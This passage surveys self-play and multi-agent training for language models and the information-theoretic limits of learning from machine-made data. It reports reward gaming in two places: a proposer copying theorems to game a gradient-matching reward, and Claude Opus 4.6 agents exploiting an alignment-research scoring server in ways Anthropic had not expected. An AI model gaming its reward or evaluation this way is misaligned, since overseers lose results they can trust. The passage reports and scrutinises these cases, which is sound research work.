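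Another response is to return to games, where the rules determine the result and the proposer can't manipulate it. SPIRAL (2025) trained language models to play themselves at three games that people had written as text: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker, and a negotiation game. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent more. One model writes the rules, and another turns them into code inside a template whose scoring code it can't change. A third model, from a different family, writes its own version from the same rules, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on who won. This produced 26 new games, which the researchers combined with the original three and expanded into 336 variants.

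The student plays each of the many variants only a few times, so it is hard to tell whether a good result came from good play or an easy game. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If the player who moves first wins a game 70% of the time, that player's expected result is +0.4, so a win should count as only +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. GameSmith estimates the expected result from recent plays of the same game and a prediction based on similar games. If four recent plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, GameSmith weights them equally and uses 0.3.

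GameSmith raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5% to 64.9% on 13 reasoning tests, but most of the gain came from distillation. Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger, first played the games against itself, and the smaller model learned from its written reasoning and moves. This raised the smaller model's score to 62.5%, and its own self-play then added only 2.4 points. In the other three models tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

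Increasing the variety of games from 4 families to 23, with the amount of training data held constant, raised the student's average after distillation from 59.1% to 63.5%. When the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, the student's average fell to 28.8%, well below where it had started. The games seem useful here mainly because they give a strong teacher something to reason about.

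### Rewarding a problem for its effect on the solver

*CompassPlay* replaces the success rate with an estimate of what the solver would learn. For any worked solution, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how to change each parameter to make that solution more probable. *CompassPlay* compares the gradient g from a new problem with the gradient g* from a small set of reference problems that represent the skill the developer wants. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

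$$r=\frac{g\cdot g^{*}}{\|g\|\,\|g^{*}\|}$$

The reward is 1 if the problem and the reference would change the solver in the same direction, 0 if the changes are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. In a toy model with two parameters, a problem with gradient (3, 4) and a reference with gradient (1, 0) give a reward of 0.6. A problem with gradient (30, 40) gives the same reward, so the proposer can't raise it just by making the change larger.

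In Absolute Zero's setup, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, replacing the original reward with this one raised the average score from 56.9% to 58.4% in coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics. The mathematics result is uncertain because scores varied by almost 3 points across three runs. *CompassPlay* also uses less compute than SOAR, a more direct method that trains a copy of the solver on each group of problems and measures whether it improves. Twenty steps of the researchers' own version of SOAR took 109 GPU hours, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay* took 95.

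A proposer can exploit this reward too. In a second experiment, the model had to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. The proposer based each new theorem on one the solver had already proved, and that proof also served as the reference. The easiest way to match a gradient is to copy the theorem it came from. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. With that correction, the solver proved as many theorems as with the ordinary difficulty reward and used 40% fewer GPU hours, though each method had only one run.

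### What people supply in "zero data" training

Several of these systems claim to need no human data. The claim is usually true in the narrow sense that people did not write examples for that stage of training, but people still contributed in other ways:

| System | What it does without | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | The rules of Go, the scoring and the search method |
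| Absolute Zero | Selected problems and answers | The base model's training text, Python, three kinds of problem and one seed program |
| R-Zero | Selected problems and answers | The base model's training text, the choice of mathematics, and the limits on difficulty |
| J-Zero | Outside tasks | The base model's training text and the preferences behind its first judge |
| OPT-Zero | Annotated examples and a teacher model | The base model's training text, optimisation software and a detailed definition of a good problem |
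| GameSmith | Annotated examples | The training text of all its models, and three templates with their scoring code |

OPT-Zero, the method in Jiang, Wu and colleagues' *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), trains a model to turn descriptions of practical decisions, such as how to schedule deliveries, into equations that standard software such as Gurobi can solve. That software contains decades of human work on optimisation. The researchers also wrote a five-part score for the structure of a problem, which rewards features such as constraints that depend on one another. Replacing their structured reward with a simple pass or fail made the results worse, so the model learned partly from the researchers' own idea of a useful problem.

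Self-play in language models depends most on the base model. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every game of Go ends in a result. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a working Python program, so Absolute Zero's loop would have almost nothing to reward. Zhao and colleagues' seed program only returned its input, and they say the base model could have started without it. The model's earlier training on code mattered more. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model began self-play 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

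People also supply the tests that show when to stop training. R-Zero's rewards come entirely from its own two models, and a solver's answers can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter model had peaked in the third round by testing it on human-written mathematics problems with known answers.

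## Training many agents together

Self-play trains a model mostly against itself. A developer can also train a group of agents with different strategies, skills or roles, so that each has to adapt to the others. Having several finished models work together on one task is different, because better organisation can improve their results without changing any model's parameters, and that isn't learning in the sense used here. *AutoSwarm* (2026), for example, coordinates agents on long programming tasks by assigning responsibilities, reviewing the work and controlling handovers between them. It reports that this raised the pass rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models.

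Developers can have a group of agents produce data together, such as a discussion of a mathematics problem, and then fine-tune one or more of the agents on it. They can also train the agents at the same time, so that each agent's progress changes the problem the others face.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

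| Games played so far | New behaviour | What the other team now faced |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Hiders can't stay out of sight for long |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | Seekers can't see in |
| About 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter | The shelter is no longer safe |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Seekers have no ramp near the shelter |
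| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | Any unlocked box is a danger |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | No further stage appeared |

This is an automatic curriculum, a sequence of problems that the agents create for one another. The hiders solved their problem by building a shelter, which became the seekers' next problem, so no proposer was needed. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Surfing worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.

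The curriculum depended heavily on the setup. Fewer stages appeared when the games varied less, and agents trained with much smaller batches never learned to defend against ramps. The strategies were also fairly specific to the game. On separate tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents trained on hide-and-seek often learned faster or scored higher than agents starting from scratch, but the differences were not large.

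### AlphaStar's league

An automatic curriculum can also cycle through the same strategies, like the versions of the rock-paper-scissors program. This was a risk in StarCraft II, a video game in which players command hundreds of units with incomplete information. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft program, in a league of different agents. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races (the kinds of army a player can choose).

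A main agent played against itself and the rest of the league. Its main exploiter trained only to beat that agent, while the league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to a model trained on human games, which kept the opponents varied. An exploiter that played poorly overall could still be useful if it had one tactic the main agent couldn't counter. The attackers that beat KataGo worked in a similar way, but AlphaStar met its exploiters during training and could learn to defend against them.

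AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). It did so only when training began with human demonstrations, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). Training such a varied group of agents also took a lot of computing power. DeepMind ran the league for 14 days with 16 of Google's TPU chips for each agent. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so about three-quarters of the chips were used to train opponents.

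### An expert that leaves

An agent can also learn from a more skilled agent without competing against it. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained an agent to find its way through simulated worlds alongside an expert. Suppose the right route goes from a red marker to a blue one and then to a green one. Alone, the agent would have to find this order by trial and error, but it can follow the expert instead.

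If the expert always stayed, the agent could succeed by following it without remembering anything. The researchers therefore sometimes removed the expert during training, a technique they called expert dropout. The agent then had to remember the route to keep earning rewards. After training, it could still reproduce a demonstrated route long after the expert had left, as long as the episode hadn't ended. The researchers found that expert dropout was necessary, along with memory, a tendency to attend to the expert and automatic variation of the training worlds.

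The agent could also learn from a single human demonstration, although it had never trained on human data, according to DeepMind's *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022). Training had changed its parameters so that it was good at learning from demonstrations, but the agent stored a new route only in its memory for that episode.

### Two buttons and a stranger

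Self-play is less reliable in cooperative games than in two-player zero-sum ones, because the best action depends on what the partner does. Suppose two agents each press a left or right button without communicating, and both earn 1 if they choose the same button and 0 otherwise. If they press the left button with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is

$$R=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

Two copies that both start by pressing left 50% of the time earn 0.5 on average. If chance raises both to 60%, they earn 0.52, and further training pushes them towards always pressing left. A small shift the other way leads them to always press right. Either way they get a perfect score, but agents from two separate training runs have a 50% chance of having learned opposite buttons and earning nothing when paired.

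Now suppose that 80% of people press the left button. An agent that has learned to press left earns 0.8 on average with a human partner, while one that has learned to press right earns 0.2. The agent can't learn which button to choose from more self-play, because the rules treat the buttons identically and don't include people's preference for left.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a partial remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Other-play randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game for each agent during training, so the agents can't agree on an arbitrary choice. In the example, one agent's "left" may be the other's "right", so any agreement to press one of these buttons works only half the time. If the game also has a third button that gives a reward of 0.9 when both agents press it, that button is a better choice, and other-play leads them to it. Ordinary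 self-play tends to ignore it, because two copies can get a reward of 1 by agreeing on either of the other buttons.

Hu and colleagues tested a version with ten levers, nine giving a reward of 1 and one giving 0.9. Self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other training runs, while other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

### Hanabi and Diplomacy

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other limited hints about colour or number and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with agents trained separately by the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

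Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar agents to 15.32 by randomly swapping the colours. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Twenty people recruited from a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

Other-play achieved this without human data, but it can't discover which conventions people use. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) found that its agents tend to hint a card's number to signal that the card is safe to play. Hu and colleagues said that experienced players don't typically play the way their other-play agent did, though people could easily understand its play. Some of the same researchers later used records of human games to train agents that scored better with varied human partners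 than expert players did.

Human data proved even more important in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In 2021 researchers at Meta trained an agent entirely through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with the strategies of agents trained on human games. A later agent, Diplodocus, learned through self-play with a penalty for moving too far from human play. In a tournament with 62 people, two versions ranked first and third. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiated in English, learned from human games and messages. In an online league, it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

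In the two-button game, an agent that starts by imitating people presses left 80% of the time, so self-play strengthens the human convention instead of leading to a random one.

### Fine-tuning a group of debaters

Language models learn many human conventions from their pretraining text, so the more pressing question is whether training several of them together is worth the extra compute. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a model each answered every problem, then wrote a new answer after reading a summary of the others' answers. The most common final answer became the label, as in R-Zero, with no check against a reference.

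The researchers fine-tuned each of the three answering models on its own first answers that matched the label. They also trained three critics on discussions that had corrected a wrong answer or kept a right one. These are the scores, in per cent, on competition mathematics problems after one round of training on 500 problems:

| Model | No training, no debate | Debate without training | One fine-tuned model, no debate | Debate between copies of one fine-tuned model | Debate between separately fine-tuned models |
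|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

For Phi-3, debate alone accounted for 7.8 of the 13.2 points gained. Training separate models instead of one added 2 to 5 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but all four are positive.

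The advantage grew with more training. After five rounds, the separately trained Phi-3 models reached 66.0%, while the version with one fine-tuned model stopped improving after the first round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in the separate models' answers.

The comparison with one fine-tuned model is reasonably fair at run time, because copies of that model hold a similar debate. It is unequal in training, because the developer has to train six models instead of one. The researchers acknowledge that their method takes substantially more compute. Using the same extra compute to repeat this procedure might not help a single model, whose performance had already begun to decline, but reinforcement learning with a verifier would be a stronger alternative.

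### Training models to discuss

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models as the models discussed problems with each other. A trained verifier scored each answer, and a model's reward also depended on the later answers of everyone in the discussion. A model could therefore benefit from giving a wrong answer if it contained an idea that helped the others.

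A simplified version of their theory shows why it may be necessary to train both partners. Suppose a problem takes two turns and needs an unusual idea from each agent. Contributing such an idea gives an agent a 40% chance of being right in the first turn, while working alone gives it 60%. If both contribute, they are certain to be right in the second turn. Otherwise, each has a 60% chance again. With one point for each right answer, an agent that contributes expects

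$$0.4+\pi\times1+(1-\pi)\times0.6=1+0.4\pi$$

where π is the probability that its partner contributes. Working alone in both turns earns 1.2. If the partner contributes 30% of the time and never changes, contributing earns only 1.12, so training teaches the agent to work alone. But if both agents learn to contribute, each earns 1.4.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained two copies of Phi-3 over three turns and tested the result with three agents. Some of what the agents learned carried over to other tasks. On school mathematics, untrained agents fell from 67.7% after the first turn to 64.0% after the third, while agents trained to discuss whether one statement follows from another rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. Agents trained on mathematics also improved on that other task through discussion. A model trained on mathematics did no better than before when it answered alone, which suggests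 that it had mainly learned to use the discussion.

Examples of good discussions were not enough to teach this. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,280 of the best discussions, its third-turn accuracy fell to 52.5%.

Giving untrained models twice as many tokens for each answer didn't help. But this test doesn't compare the agents with a single trained model. Three agents taking three turns write nine answers, so a fairer baseline is one model that writes nine answers and takes a majority vote. Phi-3 alone was right 60.9% of the time. If its attempts were independent, a majority of nine would be right about 75% of the time, more than the 72.0% reached through discussion. Real attempts often share mistakes, so the actual figure could be lower. An even better test would use the same compute to train one model to revise its own answers, which is what MAPoRL becomes with a single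 agent.

### Kimi K2.5's trained orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a group of agents in which Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The orchestrator learns to divide a task and assign the parts to subagents, which are earlier versions of the model with fixed parameters. If the final answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which agent caused the mistake, and training all the agents at once can be unstable. Fixing the subagents' parameters avoids both problems but prevents them from adapting to the orchestrator.

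The orchestrator's main reward depends on the result. Early in training, it also earns two other rewards. One is for creating subagents, because otherwise it may do everything itself. The other is for subtasks that the subagents finish, because otherwise it may create many subagents with no useful work. Moonshot gradually reduces both of these rewards to zero.

Moonshot limits the length of a run by its critical steps:

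$$\text{Critical steps}=\sum_t\left(S_{main}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{sub,i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage t, the critical-step count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 20 and 60, the count is 61, although the agents take 91 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 30 steps reduces the count to 31 without reducing the work. The measure therefore encourages agents to finish sooner, but not to use less computing.

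On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. The single agent reached 74.9% when software cleared its history whenever it grew too long, which reduced the swarm's advantage to 3.5 points. The swarm could also use far more computing, since each subagent had its own limit of 100 steps. The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, which involves gathering many pieces of information, it reached the same scores as a single agent 3 to 4.5 times faster.

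These results reflect both what the orchestrator learned and the benefit of using more agents at run time. To separate the two, Moonshot would have to compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one under the same limits, and with a single agent trained and run with the same total compute. Outsiders can't easily make these comparisons because Moonshot has not published enough to reproduce the training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

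Later work has tested run-time orchestration more than training. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but saved at least as much time, because the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator divides the work.

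## Whether machine-made data can teach anything new

Language models that set their own problems tend to stop improving after a few rounds. A general argument suggests that this is no accident, because training on machine-made data can never teach a model anything new:

1. A model's output depends only on its parameters, its prompt and chance.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
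3. A capability is information about the world.
4. Therefore, training on a model's output cannot add a capability.

The conclusion is false as stated, since student models have learned from distillation and synthetic text to solve problems they previously failed. But the claim about processing is close to a mathematical theorem, so the argument must still rule something out.

### The data processing inequality

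The theorem is called the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If someone produces Y from data D and has no other access to X, then

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;D)$$

Suppose a bridge was equally likely to be open or closed on a certain day, and the only record is a diary that is right 90% of the time. The diary contains 0.53 bits of information about whether the bridge was open. A model that repeats the diary's entry correctly 90% of the time will be right about the bridge 82% of the time, so its report contains only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would contain 0.53 bits, and rewording the diary or reasoning about it cannot produce more.

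The proof divides the information that D and Y jointly contain about X in two ways:

$$I(X;D)+I(X;Y\mid D)=I(X;Y)+I(X;D\mid Y)$$

The term I(X;Y|D) is the information Y adds about X for someone who already has D. It is zero because D was the only source for Y. The term I(X;D|Y) can't be negative, so I(X;Y) can't be larger than I(X;D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. If X is whatever determines the right answers and $Z_t$ is the model after t rounds, then

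$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

Random sampling makes no difference, because a random number contains no information about X.

Li and colleagues call this a closed loop, and they saw one go wrong in their own work. They repeatedly trained a judge model on its earlier judgements of whether answers met requirements that the judge had to infer from the conversation. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so it doesn't by itself predict such a decline. They attribute the loss to finite samples and imperfect training.

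### What the student lacks

The inequality limits what a teacher's output can contain, but a student that knows less than its teacher can still learn from that output. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from their student's training images, the student still learned about threes from the teacher's probabilities, although the teacher gained no information by producing them.

A model can learn from another that is no stronger than itself. Suppose one model has read only about chemistry and another only about law. Each can teach the other, and both can end up knowing more than either did at the start. The inequality applies to the pair, whose combined information can't grow through their exchanges alone. The sceptical argument therefore works only when applied to a whole group of models and everything they have learned.

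### Prompts and verifiers

A model's output depends only on its parameters, its prompt and chance, but a developer can put new information in the prompt. For example, a model that rewrites an encyclopedia article can pass on facts that its parameters don't contain. Search results and program output bring in information in the same way.

A verifier also adds information, and Li and colleagues show where it enters the inequality. If S is the outside signal, the bound for each round becomes

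$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information the signal adds about the right answers, beyond what the model already contains. A simple accept-or-reject verdict adds little. If a checker accepts one attempt in eight, each acceptance supplies at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and each rejection supplies at most 0.19 bits, because rejections are more likely. A method such as STaR, which keeps only correct attempts, therefore gets at most 3 bits from the checker for each solution it keeps, regardless of length.

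Right-or-wrong verdicts can supply little information in total. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems in training. A rare acceptance can supply several bits, but verdicts average at most one bit each, so the total was at most about 5.3 million bits, or 0.66 megabytes, about the size of one novel in plain text. Yet the model's score on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold. The problems also supplied information, and some of the ability was probably latent in the base model. Even so, the number of bits a model receives seems to be a poor guide to how much its performance can improve.

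Li and colleagues say this efficiency comes partly from verdicts treating all correct answers equally. Suppose a theorem has 1,024 equally good proofs. A student that learns to reproduce one reference proof has to learn 10 bits about which proof the developer chose, and none of this helps it prove other theorems. A checker accepts all 1,024, so a student trained on its verdicts doesn't have to learn those 10 bits. This is a plausible reason why reinforcement learning often generalises better than imitation, though they describe their framework as mainly qualitative and it doesn't predict how many examples a method will need.

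A model can also learn the wrong thing from outside information. In another of their projects, Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct solutions all from Google's Gemini and incorrect ones all from Xiaomi's MiMo. Gemini's answers were longer and had a distinctive style, and the judge learned to recognise those features. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. The problem disappeared when they rebalanced the sources so that length and style no longer predicted whether a solution was correct.

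### A perfect chess player needs only the rules

Equating knowledge with information about the world makes sense for a fact, such as the date of a battle, but less sense for a skill. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited time could work it out from the rules. A book of best moves would give that player no new information, in the usual sense of information theory, but every real player would learn a great deal from it.

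A model can also contain information that it can't use. In the earlier experiment on biographies, models memorised the facts but couldn't answer questions about them until the training text included varied versions of the biographies. A small Qwen model improved after training on text it had generated without a prompt, even though this text added no outside information.

Mutual information also leaves out the student model. Alemohammad and colleagues compared text written by this Qwen model with text written by a small Llama model. The Qwen model's average prediction error was almost the same on both, at 9.10 and 9.01 per token, but only training on its own text helped it. A theory of what a model can learn from data has to account for that model and its limits.

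### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for an observer with limited computing. Their measure builds on an old idea, that a good explanation of some data gives the shortest total description. The description has two parts. One is a program P that assigns probabilities to the data, and the other is the extra bits needed to record the actual data X with the help of those probabilities. They allow only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose

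$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of the chosen program, |P*|, is the epiplexity. It measures the structure this observer can learn from the data. The second part, calculated for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 900,000 bits of a file unexplained, and a 50,000-bit program leaves 700,000. The longer program has the smaller total, 750,000 bits against 901,000, so the file's epiplexity is that program's length, 50,000 bits. If the longer program is too slow for the time limit, the shorter one is used instead, and the epiplexity falls to 1,000 bits. A long record of coin flips has almost no epiplexity at any time limit, because a very short program describes it as well as possible.

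Computation can increase these quantities even when it adds no information in the usual sense. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips, even though the string contains no more ordinary information than the seed. A model can still learn almost nothing from the string, so making data hard to predict isn't enough to make it useful for training.

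A one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, comes closer to a useful exercise. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the standard candidate. If a text gives the primes first, a model can predict the product by multiplying. If it gives the product first, the model has to find its factors. In ordinary information theory the order makes no difference to the total:

$$H(X)+H(Y\mid X)=H(Y)+H(X\mid Y)$$

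Finzi and colleagues prove that the two sides differ for a fast observer if suitable one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. More of the data looks random to that observer in the hard direction.

Some problems are easier to create than to solve, and Liu and colleagues use this to explain how self-play might help a model even though its parameters are the only source of information. For example, the proposer can multiply two primes and give the solver the harder task of factoring the product. If the solver can only just make progress, it may have to develop a method that the proposer never used.

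The proofs do not establish how much a model can learn this way. The result about order concerns apparent randomness, not learnable structure. Another proof shows that epiplexity can grow without limit as data gets longer, but guarantees only logarithmic growth, which Finzi and colleagues call very modest. The evidence for larger amounts of epiplexity comes from experiments.

### More structure than the program that made the data

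Measuring epiplexity exactly would require a search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up the gap between the model's prediction error at each point in training and its final error. The sum is small if the model learns a pattern at once or never learns one, and large if the error keeps falling for a long time.

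They first used cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Three rules took the same computing to run and were almost the same length as programs, but gave very different results:

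| Rule | Behaviour | What looks random | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Repeats regularly | Little | Little |
| Rule 30 | Looks chaotic | Almost everything | Almost nothing |
| Rule 54 | Forms patterns that move and collide | A moderate amount | Much more |

A second experiment used human chess games. One model read the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another read the final position followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one trained on the harder order was significantly better at estimating who was winning. Both models had the same number of games to learn from, so the difference came from the extra work of predicting the harder order.

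A model can also learn a method that the source of its data never used. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this. A program created a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other symbol, and used it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The program hid part of the table from the model, so the best way to predict the sequence was to look up the visible entries and infer the hidden ones from the earlier symbols. The model learned to do both, although the program had only looked entries up.

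These experiments show that simple, fixed processes can produce data from which a limited model learns a lot, but not that what it learns will be useful. A model trained on rule 54 may learn mostly about that rule, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not it is relevant to a task.

### How a student can exceed all its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which a student that only imitates can do better than its best teacher. They define transcendence as a model scoring higher on average than every expert who supplied its training data.

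Suppose many chess players face a position with five possible moves. Each player chooses the right move 60% of the time and each of the other four 10%. A model that imitates them perfectly and samples from these probabilities will also be right 60% of the time. But if it always picks the most common move, it will always be right. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, so the right move's probability rises to 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

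Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't outperform its best teacher without a step such as low-temperature sampling, at least when all the teachers face the same positions. Its behaviour is the average of theirs, and an average score can't be higher than the best one. Low temperature makes the model follow something like a majority vote of its teachers. This removes mistakes that differ from teacher to teacher but strengthens those they share. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, their mistake is the most common move, and the model will choose it every time.

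To test this, researchers trained 50-million-parameter models on the text of human chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games between players below a certain rating. At a very low sampling temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform those players.

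This is probably because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. In common positions, players in the 1,500 group chose from a narrower range of moves than those in the weaker groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1,500- and 2,000-rated players. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a single blunder could decide the game. The researchers warn that their results show a model removing errors and aren't evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

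Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the majority-vote effect skill denoising and add two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. In skill selection, the model learns which experts to follow on each subject, which works if experts write more about what they know. A model trained on writing by lawyers and cryptographers can then answer questions about both fields. In skill generalisation, the model combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could, such as whether the law permits a certain kind of encryption.

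Tests of these ideas used simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts, so that the student, GPT-2, couldn't have seen the answers before. In the denoising tests, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 such experts, the student gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. In the selection tests, each expert knew only 1% of the facts in some tests and 10% in others. The student could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. The generalisation tests used questions that required one fact from each of two experts. For example, if one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a student that learns both facts may be able to name the river.

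All three cases are compatible with the data processing inequality. The right move was already the most common one in the players' games, and the answer about the river follows from two facts in the data. The student does better than any single expert because it can use all the data together.

The same principles apply when the experts are models, but their errors are less likely to be independent. Ten models trained on much of the same web text may share a mistake that ten people with different educations would not, so their most common answer is less reliable. Selection seems easier to arrange. In the multi-teacher distillation described earlier, the developers had each specialist score answers only in its own field, so one student could learn from all of them.

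### Learning from a weaker teacher

A student can also outperform a single teacher if it already has knowledge that the teacher's labels lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The small model labelled examples of a task, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes.

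They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$PGR=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, with a term added to the training objective to make GPT-4 favor its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method recovered much less of the gap when GPT-4 was trained to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

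GPT-4 had acquired the extra ability in pretraining, not from the small model, whose labels mainly indicated which task to perform. Unlike denoising, this process lets the student correct a mistake its teacher makes consistently, as long as the student's own knowledge is strong enough to override the label. The advantage disappears if the student learns to imitate the teacher's mistakes.

Later tests show that the method can be fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text classification with examples unlike those in training. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 11% of the gap for a Llama model and 30% for a Qwen model. One way of combining three weak teachers left both students worse than a weak teacher. RAVEN, the paper's own method, also used three weak teachers and recovered 75% and 86%. The whole gap was only about 4 percentage points for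 each model, so these large differences in the share recovered are small differences in accuracy.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much larger recovery. The teacher was an old Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum and access to a server that scored their methods, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

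The server's scores depended on the correct answers, so they gave the agents information that the weak teacher didn't have and let them keep methods that happened to suit this test. Anthropic reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not expected, and warns of overfitting. The Decoder adds that the gains vanished in production. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that agents can find a method that scores well, but much weaker evidence that weak labels alone are enough.

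### What the sceptical argument still rules out

A narrower version of the argument holds. A closed group of models can't gain information about the world beyond what they and their data jointly contain. If none of them has any evidence about who won last night's football match, generating a million reports of it won't help them determine the winner, and they need an outside source for the result.

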